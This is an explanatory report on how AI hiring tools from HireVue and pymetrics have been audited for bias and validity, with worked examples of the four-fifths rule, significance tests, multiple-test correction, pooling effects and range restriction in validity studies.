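Engler criticized the announcement in Fast Company that month, in an article reposted in Low (2021), *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*. He argued that HireVue had used a narrow audit to suggest that all its assessments were unbiased, when the audit hadn't examined the ones that had drawn criticism, which used facial analysis or predicted employees' performance. He couldn't quote the report to prove this because he'd had to agree not to share it in any way in order to download it.

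In his Brookings paper, he wrote that ORCAA had read documentation of a single assessment but had not analysed HireVue's data or tested its models. He granted that the audit may have helped the company improve and that it created slightly more transparency than a purely private review.

Parker told VentureBeat that HireVue had not mischaracterized the audit and that he was proud of the outcome. Zuloaga told HR Brew that the company had not limited ORCAA's access. She said ORCAA had asked for several specific analyses of the data and models, and her team had supplied them all.

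Her answer deals with the suspicion that HireVue hid something. But it implies that HireVue's scientists did the calculations and ORCAA reviewed them, which is close to what Engler objected to. Engler is right about the press release, since ORCAA's own text contradicts the word "representative".

### What Landers examined

Richard Landers is a work psychologist who studies game-based tests. According to the executive summary he wrote for HireVue (2020), he compared the company's methods with the Uniform Guidelines and two sets of professional standards. He took the video interview and all the games as an applicant would, questioned the staff and collected 983 pages of documents. Before drafting, he spent nine hours in meetings and nine hours reading. His reading rate works out at about 110 pages an hour, although he reviewed the final documents while drafting. HireVue saw an early version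 and suggested factual corrections, and Landers decided on the final text.

Landers most strongly praised how HireVue analyses a job before choosing a test. The company surveys or interviews 10 to 15 high performers and a similar number of their managers, and asks which competencies a new employee must have on arrival. Landers also judged the interview scores reliable. When candidates took an interview twice, about 37 days apart on average, their scores correlated at 0.72, where 1 would mean perfect consistency.

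The human ratings behind those scores were weaker. HireVue has trained evaluators watch videos and rate each candidate on competencies such as composure, then builds a model to predict the average rating. The evaluators' agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.72 depending on the competency, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Landers considered this a bit low but said the figures might not be comparable with published ones. The weakness also affects ORCAA's audit, because it used human ratings of this kind as its benchmark for video scores.

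HireVue also reported an average correlation of 0.47 with job outcomes across 20 studies. Landers could not tell exactly what those outcomes were, because the company identified them only by labels such as "job performance" and "turnover". In two other studies, HireVue withheld the names of the client and of the psychologists who had approved the work. Many of its validity estimates for the games apparently came from the same people whose data it had used to develop the scoring, which tends to make a test look better than it is.

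The games varied a great deal. HireVue had no reliability figures for those meant to measure emotional intelligence, and had never compared its impulse-control game with an existing measure of impulse control. The "emotional stability" scale in its personality game correlated more strongly with an established measure of extraversion than with one of emotional stability, so employers who used it to assess emotional stability may have been measuring extraversion instead.

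Landers nevertheless concluded that the audit "exposed no weaknesses that critically undermine HireVue's approach". The press release from HireVue (2021) quotes that conclusion and mentions none of these gaps. Its example of an area for improvement is the need to blend structured interviews with conversational AI and chatbots. HireVue's *Download IO Psychology Audit Description by Landers Workforce Science LLC* offered the report "for review only".

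Landers later took up a research fellowship with HireVue, which the company called a "logical extension" of the audit. An auditor who may work with a company again has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The fellowship doesn't show that Landers was lenient, though, and the summary records enough faults to suggest he wasn't.

### Whether the audits could have settled the dispute

Neither audit could have shown whether a candidate's face predicts how well that person will work. ORCAA recorded worries that visual features made candidates uncomfortable, and that people with head or face coverings would end up in human review more often. Its benchmark for video scores couldn't test whether faces predict performance, because human raters see the face too. If they favour people who smile, a model that counts smiles will match their ratings more closely, whether or not smiling people do better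 work. Landers's summary doesn't discuss facial analysis.

To test the claim, an auditor would have needed job outcomes recorded by people who hadn't seen the interviews. The auditor could then build one model from candidates' words and another from their words and faces, and check whether the second better predicted outcomes for candidates whose data wasn't used to build either model. The auditor would have to repeat the comparison for groups whose expressions the software might misread, including people with disabilities.

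HireVue's own research came closest to such a test. Its result counted against a feature the company had sold for years, which makes it easier to believe than a favourable one would have been. Even if faces had turned out to be predictive, using them would still have been a problem. Raghavan and colleagues warn that facial expressions can carry information about ethnicity and about mental and physical health, so a model might predict well by using facts that an employer is not allowed to consider.

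### What 18 vendors told the public

HireVue was unusual in publishing anything from an outside auditor. Raghavan and colleagues searched 18 vendors' websites in 2019 and found far more about bias than about validity. Fifteen vendors at least mentioned bias. Seven discussed legal compliance or adverse impact in their own assessments, and three of those (HireVue, pymetrics and PredictiveHire) named the four-fifths rule. Only five gave any information on validation, and two of those said only that they had done it.

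Good & Co. had the best validation studies, but they covered only its psychometric questionnaire. It published no similar studies of the algorithm that used the answers to recommend people for "culture fit". The researchers looked only at public material, so some vendors may have been doing more than they disclosed.

Every vendor that made a concrete claim about fairness used the term to mean equal selection rates. Several applied the four-fifths rule during development. They built a model, compared selection rates across groups, removed or gave less weight to features that correlate with race or sex, and compared again. HireVue and pymetrics said this could greatly reduce adverse impact with little loss of accuracy. If a vendor succeeds, its clients also have no duty to validate the model under the Uniform Guidelines. Raghavan and colleagues observe that validation then becomes a business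 decision.

An outside audit that compares selection rates after such a procedure checks numbers the developer has already adjusted. Landers found HireVue's similar pass rates "quite unsurprising" for this reason. The audit can still catch a mistake, or a model that behaves differently with new applicants, but any competent vendor should be expected to get a good result, even if its test is useless.

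### A regulator's audits

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, asked every provider it audited the same set of questions. Between August 2023 and May 2024, its staff read policies and design documents and interviewed technical and compliance staff at companies that make recruitment tools and had agreed to be audited. ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports 296 recommendations, of which the companies accepted 97% in full and the rest in part. Where serious risks remained, the auditors followed up and looked at evidence of progress, which ORCAA did not do.

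They found problems that vendors would not have publicised. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. One provider had launched its tool without a planned accuracy test, relying on it being "at least better than random". The tool's grades were only indicative, however, and recruiters could change them. Another provider couldn't show that it kept its test data separate from its training data.

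Many providers used the American four-fifths rule to check for bias, but several had never asked candidates for their ethnicity or gender and guessed it instead, often from a name. The ICO considers such guesses too inaccurate for the purpose, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a tool passes 50% of white applicants and 30% of black applicants, a ratio of 0.6, and the two groups are equally large. If the guesses put a random 30% of each group into the other, the measured rates become

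white: 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 30% = 44%

black: 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 50% = 36%

The ratio is now 36/44, or 0.82, and the tool passes.

The ICO's audits tested compliance with data protection law, so accuracy mattered mainly as one condition of processing personal data fairly. They excluded generative AI and biometric tools, such as emotion detection in video interviews, and therefore did not cover the issue that had made HireVue notorious. Because the public report doesn't name the companies in its examples, an employer can learn from it what tends to go wrong, but not whether a product it plans to buy has those faults.

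The ICO's follow-up, *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026), looked at employers. More than 30 spoke to the regulator voluntarily, and the ICO states that this was "not an audit or investigation". It concluded that many were probably letting software make decisions without meaningful human involvement, which triggers extra legal safeguards. DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026) says many employers don't acknowledge that they do this, and describes the ICO's report as a strong signal that enforcement may follow. Employers could make the same mistake under New York's law.

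### Questions for a published audit

HireVue now sells an AI interviewer, and its *Our science* advertises "annual independent audits". When any vendor makes a claim like this, a reader can ask five questions about the audit behind it.

- **Which product and version?** The 2020 audits can't vouch for an interviewer built later. Even under an unchanged name, as Andrew Burt of the auditing firm bnh.ai told VentureBeat, the data and models change and clients put old models to new uses.
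- **Which jobs?** A vendor may have hundreds of models. Engler recommends examining a random sample, possibly divided by type of job, which keeps a vendor from offering only its best one.
- **Whose data?** HireVue checked several of its games on paid online volunteers, who had no job at stake. The source of the race and sex labels matters as well.
- **Who paid, and on what terms?** Engler would have the client pay before it sees the results, and would bar any other financial tie. The contract should also let the auditor publish without the client's approval.
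- **Which claims went untested?** The sales material is the place to start. The outside audits that HireVue announced in 2023 covered race, gender and the two combined. An employer that bought the product because it promised to find better workers would have to look elsewhere for evidence of that, and an applicant of 58 would learn nothing about how it treats older people.

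## Testing for adverse impact

To test a hiring algorithm for adverse impact, an auditor compares the share of applicants the software let through in each group, then checks whether the gap is large and whether chance could explain it. The result depends on which jobs the auditor groups together, where the cut-off is, and how many applicants stated their race or sex. The game-based tests from pymetrics passed an audit in 2021 and looked fair in two later analyses that combined many jobs. When outside researchers examined each job separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in about one in ten jobs.

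### The impact ratio

A group's selection rate is the number of its members who pass divided by the number who apply. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 500 Black and 500 White people apply for a finance job, and the software passes 200 of the Black applicants and 300 of the White ones. The selection rates are 40% and 60%, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is about 0.67.

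Black selection rate: 200 / 500 = 40%

White selection rate: 300 / 500 = 60%

impact ratio: 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 signals adverse impact, so this tool fails.

The agencies that wrote the Uniform Guidelines offered the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to look into, and federal appeals courts have declined to treat it as the legal test. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) explains that the rule was never a measure of legal compliance, though some vendors treat it as one. A ratio of 0.75 among a few dozen applicants may not be enough to start a case, and an employer with a ratio of 0.85 can still face one.

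The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of White and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The selective employer has a ratio of 0.75 and fails. The other has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, although its gap affects 170 of every 1,000 Black applicants, compared with five at the selective employer.

### Ruling out chance

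Even a lottery would rarely pass two groups at exactly the same rate. To judge whether chance could have produced a gap, auditors often use a two-sample z-test:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *s*₁ is the selection rate of the most selected group and *s*₂ that of the group under examination. The two groups have *n*₁ and *n*₂ applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups combined. The denominator is roughly the gap to expect from chance if the software treats the groups alike. By convention, a *z* of 1.96 or more counts as statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, only about 5% of the time.

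In the finance example, half of all applicants passed, so *p* is 0.5 and

*z* = 0.20 / √(0.25 × 0.004) = 0.20 / 0.0316 ≈ 6.3

Chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap of that size. A smaller employer might have 30 applicants from each group, with 10 Black and 14 White applicants passing. The ratio is 0.71, well below four-fifths, but *p* is 0.4 and *z* is 0.133 / 0.126, or about 1.05. Random selection would produce a gap at least this wide about 29% of the time. If two more Black applicants had passed, the ratio would have been 0.86.

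This result doesn't show that the tool has no adverse impact, because a sample of 60 people can easily miss a real difference. At the same selection rates, *z* would reach 1.96 only with about 104 applicants in each group. In very large samples, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. If 50% of 100,000 men and 49% of 100,000 women pass, *z* is about 4.5 even though the ratio is 0.98. A sensible auditor therefore looks at both the ratio and the significance test, as courts do, though courts follow no fixed formula.

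A vendor that picks its own test data can improve its audit results without changing how the tool treats real applicants. Raghavan and Kim point out that it can use a smaller dataset, which makes a statistically significant disparity less likely, or add well-qualified members of the group it fears the tool underselects.

### Testing many jobs at once

A vendor may have a separate model for each of several hundred jobs. If an auditor ran the z-test on 100 models that picked candidates at random, about five would show a significant difference by chance. In their study of pymetrics, Bommasani and colleagues account for this with a standard correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

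The auditor first converts each *z* into a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. The next step is to rank the p-values from smallest to largest and give each its own limit, 0.05 × *k*/*m*, where *k* is its rank and *m* is the number of tests. The auditor then finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and flags that job and every job ranked above it. With five jobs, the calculation might look like this:

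| Rank | p-value | Limit | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.03 | No |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.05 | No |

Four of the five jobs would have shown a significant gap if tested alone, but only two do after the correction for multiple tests. The correction is designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the flagged jobs on average, but it misses some real gaps as a result. That suits a researcher who wants to know how common adverse impact is across a vendor's models. An employer with one job to fill has less reason to care how many other companies the researcher tested, and Bommasani and colleagues accept that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement.

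### Scores and cut-offs

Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. New York's audits of these tools replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

The median may be far from the employer's actual cutoff. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and 54% of the men and 46% of the women score above the median. The ratio is 0.85, and the tool looks acceptable. But if both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width and the employer interviews only the top 10%, about 12% of the men and 8% of the women will get an interview, a ratio of about 0.7.

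Some employers don't use a cut-off. They interview candidates in ranked order until one accepts the job, or a recruiter weighs the score along with everything else. Raghavan and Kim warn that a test at a single threshold then doesn't reflect how the employer uses the tool. An auditor can reduce the problem by repeating the calculation at several cut-offs, including the ones clients use.

### Missing data and combined groups

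An auditor can compare only the applicants who stated their race or sex, and most applicants in the pymetrics data did not state their race. Missing answers do little harm if they are random, but pymetrics asked its demographic questions after the games, and applicants who did badly in the games may have been more likely to leave before reaching the questions.

The effect could be large. In the finance example, suppose only a quarter of the rejected Black applicants state their race, while half of all other applicants do. The auditor will see 100 of 175 Black applicants and 150 of 250 White applicants pass, which gives a ratio of 0.95 instead of the true 0.67.

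An audit that checks race and sex only separately can also miss a gap. A tool that rejects most Black women could still pass Black and White applicants at equal rates, and men and women at equal rates, if it favoured Black men and White women. New York City requires auditors to compare combinations of race and sex, which can reveal this gap. But each combination contains fewer people, which makes its rate less reliable, and the city's rules let an auditor omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the sample.

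### Pooling different jobs

Combining applicants for different jobs can hide a very large gap. Suppose the vendor in the finance example also screens applicants for a warehouse job, where 350 of 500 Black applicants and 250 of 500 White applicants pass.

| Job | Black applicants who pass | White applicants who pass | Impact ratio of the less selected group | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 350 of 500 (70%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.71 | 6.5 |
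| Finance | 200 of 500 (40%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.67 | 6.3 |
| Both, pooled | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 1.00 | 0 |

The pooled result shows no disparity, yet the software puts Black applicants at a disadvantage for the finance job and White applicants at a disadvantage for the warehouse job. A Black candidate rejected for the finance job does not benefit when someone else is selected for the warehouse job.

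The Uniform Guidelines call for a separate comparison for each job. New York's guidance is looser. It describes a vendor giving an auditor historical data from several employers, and according to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's worked example appears to combine all of that data.

### The 2021 audit of pymetrics

Four computer scientists at Northeastern University examined how pymetrics tested its models before clients used them, in the summer of 2020. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors, though the paper states that they did not write or alter the audit's methods or results. The company funded the audit through a grant to the university, and the auditors were paid before they delivered their findings. They could publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any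 problem.

Pymetrics adjusted its models to meet the four-fifths rule. After training a model for a job, a data scientist tested it on what the company called a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and sex, with each group equally represented. The software searched for the set of gameplay features that gave the most predictive and least biased model. The company's policy was to release a model only if every group's impact ratio was at least 0.8 at two cut-offs, one passing the top 50% of players and the other the top 30%. If no model met this standard, the company either released none or went back to the client to choose a different set of employees to train the model on.

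The auditors read the source code and worked with the full data from one client project. They had five questions:

- **Did the code calculate the ratio correctly?** It did, for men, women and five racial groups.
- **Did the models use race or sex as an input?** They didn't. The company used this information only to check the finished models.
- **Could a client cheat?** The auditors fed the software manipulated employee data, but couldn't get a biased model past the check.
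- **Could an employee bypass the check?** Nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from uploading an untested model. But the company required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.
- **Did the preparation of the data distort the result?** Some racial groups had more missing game data than others. The auditors tried other ways of filling the gaps and found little change in the ratios. The model they studied met the four-fifths rule at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile.

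The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed. They had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule and not to test combinations of race and sex. The paper's reason for excluding the combinations is that a company might be sued if it chose a less accurate model for the sake of groups the regulations don't recognize.

The auditors also did not examine what happened when real people applied. The players in the bias group had applied for other jobs, in other places, and might not resemble the applicants for a new one. The auditors recognized this and were somewhat reassured by the company's statement that it retested models on actual applicants and replaced any that failed, but they did not audit the retesting.

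This omission matters because equal selection rates in one pool of applicants don't guarantee equal rates in the next. Raghavan and Kim also warn that a developer who adjusts a model until it passes may never find out why the gap arose. But the practice does push developers to look for less discriminatory alternatives. Models that are about equally accurate can differ a good deal in their effect on minority applicants, and a developer who never compares selection rates has no way to choose among them.

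### Two reassuring averages

In 2023, researchers at pymetrics published their own figures on real applicants, covering 60 models that 26 employers had used on about 400,000 candidates. The average impact ratio was 0.93 for Black applicants and 0.97 for Hispanic applicants, both compared with White applicants, and 0.98 for women compared with men.

Individual models could still fail despite these averages. The Black–White ratio averaged 0.93 across models, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the ratios were normally distributed, about one model in ten would fall below 0.8.

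The company's New York audit of July 2025 pooled the applicants themselves. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, ran the tests on data from 2024, and the auditing firm BABL AI reviewed them. *Understanding Your Assessment*, pymetrics' summary for candidates, reports that Black applicants had the highest selection rate, 59.0%, and Asian applicants the lowest of the four large groups, 53.9%. The lowest published ratio for race was therefore 0.91. The summary says that the assessments "are fair", but the auditor's report states that the audit did not certify the model as bias-free.

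Because of the 2% rule, the audit gives no ratio for the 2,440 applicants who reported two or more races, although that is plenty of people for a reliable comparison. Their selection rate was 52.7%, so the ratio would have been 0.89.

### The 2026 study, job by job

In May 2026, Bommasani and colleagues published the analysis missing from the earlier work, using records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions. The company that provided the data could ask the researchers to remove confidential information from the paper but could not veto their conclusions.

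The pooled results were similar to the company's own. Black applicants passed 52.5% of the time and White applicants 58.3%, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

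| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Without the correction, 136 positions would have shown adverse impact against Black applicants instead of 82. Those 82 are 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data, out of 1,746 in total. They drew a disproportionate number of applications from Black candidates, about 40,000. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the flagged positions as often as the most selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black candidates and 29,300 more from Asian candidates would have passed.

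Popular accounts of the study often confuse applications with applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), which the researchers themselves wrote, gives 26% as the share of Black applicants who applied to such positions. The correct figure for applicants is 30.7%. The article also says that these tools "increase racial bias". The study can't establish this because it has no data on how these employers chose people before they bought the software.

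The average probably hid the problem because most positions had small gaps or none, which diluted the large gaps in the rest. Stanford HAI illustrates the problem with a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs, much like the invented example above. That example fits the data only loosely, since only four positions had adverse impact against White applicants. Adverse impact against Black applicants occurred in 16.7% of computer and mathematical positions but only 3.1% of sales positions.

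Combining race with sex gives higher figures. Of the applications from Black women, 43.8% went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and for Black men the figure was 35.4%. Part of the increase may come from comparing each combined group with the most selected of at least eight groups, because with so many small groups, one is likely to have an unusually high selection rate by chance.

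The 2021 audit tested models on a reference group before launch, while the 2026 study looked at the people who actually applied, so their findings don't contradict each other. Nobody has yet established why they differ. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the 2026 study, guesses in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that some gameplay works as a proxy for race, and adds that the employees whose data trained the models probably weren't very diverse. She stresses that the study has no causal evidence. Her co-author Dan Jurafsky says much the same in Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias*.

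About 60% of applicants gave no race. As Bommasani and colleagues expect, this probably led them to undercount the total numbers of affected positions and applicants. The percentages could be too high or too low if people who answered differ from people who didn't. The study also covers a single vendor, whose games may have little in common with résumé screening, and its data end in 2022. Only 16% of applicants reported living in the United States, and more than half gave no country, so some of the flagged positions may lie outside American law.

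Harver did not respond to Fortune's request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*). The data agreement gave pymetrics the right to have the published paper describe any steps it took in response to negative findings, but the paper describes none. The company's later New York audit suggests that Black applicants did better in 2024 than in the earlier data. Because that audit pools all jobs, it can't show whether the gaps in particular jobs have closed.

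### Rejection from every position

An impact ratio compares groups, so it can't show whether the same individuals fail repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues could examine this because each applicant had a single identifier across all employers. About 84% of people applied only once. Of those who applied to exactly four positions, 10% received a "do not recommend" every time.

The researchers compared such figures with the rates expected if each decision were independent. At the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the probability of four independent rejections is about 0.418⁴, or 3%. The researchers' baseline is more precise because it uses the rejection rate of each position that a person applied to. For every number of applications they studied, the actual share of people rejected from every position they applied to was higher than this baseline.

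Their best-known figure is that 4% of people who applied to ten positions failed at all ten. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so the 4% is about 21 people. The calculation also counts positions rather than employers, so some of the ten may have been at the same company.

The software could cause applicants to fail repeatedly in two ways. First, 42 models served more than one company, so a person who failed at one company would also fail at any other company using the same model if the same gameplay was still on file. Second, and more often, companies had different models that used the same stored results and gave similar weight to similar features.

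To see whether applying more widely would help, the researchers had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants. All 939 people with usable results passed at least 52 of the models. But nobody applies for every kind of job, so they also simulated people who applied only to positions that shared applicants with their earlier choices. These simulated applicants needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

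For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment in which economists had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Total rejection in that experiment was about as common as it would be if the companies had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the pattern in the pymetrics data may therefore be distinctive of centralized algorithmic screening.

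The comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed the fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, which left the companies few differences in quality to agree about. Real applicants differ more, and ten careful recruiters might all independently reject someone who lacks a basic skill. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of applicant quality and that this affects their finding on repeated rejection. The shared models and stored scores are strong evidence that the software linked some decisions, but it is uncertain how much of the excess the software caused.

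Researchers also dispute how much harm such links do. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that a shared algorithm doesn't leave more people unemployed when the number of jobs is fixed. If every employer ranks candidates identically, the first hires the top candidate, the next hires the runner-up, and so on. The same number of people get jobs as under separate rankings, though they may be different people.

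The argument is sound for the total, but it is little help to a person shut out by a mistaken score. When employers use separate tests, the next employer's test can correct an earlier mistake. A shared algorithm loses that information, which Hedden and Raghavan themselves consider a more serious objection to it. Their model also assumes that employers work down a full ranking until they fill the job, while pymetrics gave most clients a recommendation with a fixed cut-off.

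### Gaps without evidence of validity

Repeated rejection is a mistake if the games don't identify people who would do the job badly. Bommasani and colleagues did not measure how well the games do this, so they couldn't tell whether the applicants who failed everywhere would have been good employees, or whether the 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants used better or worse models than the rest.

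The impact ratio and the z-test use only the software's decisions and the applicants' groups, so more of the same data wouldn't show whether the software is valid. Even a lottery can pass both tests. A failing ratio doesn't settle validity either, because the gap could come from a test of a skill the job requires or from a game unrelated to the job.

Wilson and colleagues also did not assess whether the games measured human abilities or whether those abilities mattered at work, because as computer scientists they did not consider themselves qualified to judge. During the audit, pymetrics confidentially presented the results of its validation studies to them. The researchers urged the company to make those results public.

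## Testing whether scores predict job performance

Finding out whether a hiring test picks good workers requires comparing people's scores with how well they do the job. Psychologists usually report the result as a correlation, which is 0 if the scores don't help predict performance and 1 if they predict it perfectly. Correlations for familiar methods such as interviews and ability tests are mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. Recent field experiments suggest that AI can improve some steps of hiring, but most of them measured whether people got or kept a job rather than how well they worked.

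### Testing staff or testing applicants

Suppose a warehouse wants to know whether a reaction-time game predicts how fast people pack boxes. It can give the game to 200 of its current packers and compare their scores with their packing records. Psychologists call this a concurrent study. In a predictive study, the warehouse gives the game to applicants, hires some of them and compares the hires' scores with their packing records six months later.

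A concurrent study, which tests current staff, takes weeks instead of months. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 80% of the studies behind the standard figures for hiring tests are concurrent. But current staff have no job at stake, so they may try less hard at a game and have less reason to flatter themselves in a personality questionnaire. The slowest packers may also have left already, so the study would miss them.

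A predictive study avoids these problems. It works best if the employer hires without looking at the scores, but few employers want to pay for a test and then go six months without using the scores.

Both designs need large samples. In a study of 50 employees, the smallest number pymetrics used to build a model, an observed correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.53.

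### What a correlation means for the people hired

If scores and performance both follow bell curves, a simple formula gives the benefit of hiring by score:

average performance of those hired = *r* × average score of those hired

Here *r* is the correlation, and both averages are in standard deviations above the average applicant. People in the top half by score have an average score of 0.80, and people in the top tenth have an average score of 1.75.

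| Correlation | Hiring the top half: average performance | Hiring the top half: share of hires who perform above average | Hiring the top tenth: average performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | +0.08 | 53% | +0.18 |
| 0.3 | +0.24 | 60% | +0.53 |
| 0.5 | +0.40 | 67% | +0.88 |

If test scores have a correlation of 0.3 with job performance, an employer that hires only the top-scoring tenth gets people who on average outperform about 70% of the applicants. That could be worth a great deal to a company with thousands of jobs to fill, but it's less impressive to someone the test rejects. If the employer hires the top-scoring half, 40% of the people it turns away would have performed above average.

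### Figures for ordinary methods

For more than twenty years, psychologists relied on a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which put the validity of both structured interviews and cognitive ability tests at 0.51. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same planned questions. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues recalculated the figures and concluded that most were considerably too high. The table compares their estimates with the old ones.

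| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | One setting in ten falls below | Black–White score gap (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Biodata, scored from past results | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
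| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 | −0.07 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.32 |
| Emotional stability questionnaire | none given | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.49 |

Biodata questionnaires ask about an applicant's past, and the employer gives more weight to answers that went with good performance in earlier data.

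The figure for ability tests may still be too high. According to Sackett and colleagues, a newer review of 113 studies from this century put it at 0.23, and its authors suspect that the older studies drew heavily on factory jobs, where performance depended less on teamwork. Ability tests are still very good at predicting how people do in training, though nobody has yet rechecked the figures for training in the same way.

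Many résumé screeners rank people by years of experience, the measure in the bottom row. On these figures, that ranking predicts job performance barely better than chance, and it puts Black applicants at a disadvantage.

The revision also weakens a common defence of ability tests. When Sackett and colleagues combined six methods using the old figures, dropping the ability test cut the correlation with performance from 0.66 to 0.46. With the new figures, the correlation falls only from 0.61 to 0.56. An employer can therefore predict performance almost as well without the method that has the largest gap between Black and White applicants, which matters for any argument about less discriminatory alternatives.

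Vendors' figures may not be directly comparable with this table, because its revised estimates are corrected for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings. That correction raises a raw correlation of 0.23 to about 0.30. HireVue's reported average of 0.47 across 20 studies would exceed the estimate for every method listed. An employer would want to know whether that figure was raw or corrected, and what outcomes the studies measured, which the company's own auditor couldn't establish. When Sackett and colleagues wrote in 2023, there was no comparable table for games, automated video interviews or other newer tools, although many of their readers had asked for one.

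### Missing outcomes

An employer can observe the performance only of people it hired. If it hired them by score, they all have fairly high scores, and this makes the test look weaker than it is. Psychologists call the problem range restriction. The correlation among those hired is

*r*′ = *r* × *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

where *r* is the correlation among all applicants and *u* is the standard deviation of scores among those hired, divided by the standard deviation among applicants. If the employer hires the top half, *u* is about 0.60. A true correlation of 0.30 then appears as

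*r*′ = 0.30 × 0.603 / √(1 − 0.09 + 0.09 × 0.363) = 0.181 / 0.971 ≈ 0.19

If it hires only the top tenth, the correlation appears as about 0.13.

A researcher who knows *u* can reverse the formula and recover the 0.30. Everyone in the dispute over the 2022 revision accepts this, but Sackett and colleagues object to where earlier researchers got *u*. Only predictive studies can provide it, because only they have applicants' scores, and earlier reviews used the average from those studies to correct the concurrent ones as well. The staff in a concurrent study, though, were hired some other way, so their scores usually vary almost as much as applicants' do. If a concurrent study finds a genuine correlation of 0.19, correcting it as though the employer had hired the top half by that test inflates it to 0.31.

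Sackett and colleagues therefore advise against any correction unless there is a sound basis for estimating *u*. The main reply, *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023), challenges this advice for concurrent studies and sets out conditions in which range restriction does matter there. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can matter, but only if the original hiring method correlated above 0.70 with the new test and the employer hired at most a tenth of its applicants. They consider it implausible that the typical study met these conditions. Other critics object that the new figure for ability tests doesn't allow for how complex the job is.

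The case against a uniform correction is convincing. An uncorrected figure can still understate a test's validity, however, so the revised estimates are better treated as conservative. An auditor who receives a corrected figure from a vendor should ask for the raw correlation, the value of *u* and whose scores were used to calculate *u*.

Even with the right value of *u*, the correction can't replace the missing outcomes, because it assumes that the relationship between scores and performance is the same among the people the employer rejected. It can also go wrong if recruiters used other information. If they hired low scorers only when something else about them was outstanding, the low scorers on the staff would be unusually good, and the test would look worse than it is. An employer could find out how low scorers usually perform by hiring a few applicants at random from below the cut-off,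 but that is expensive if the test works.

### Accuracy at what?

Vendors often report accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right. If 90% of new employees stay for three months, a model that predicts everyone will stay is 90% accurate but doesn't help an employer choose between applicants.

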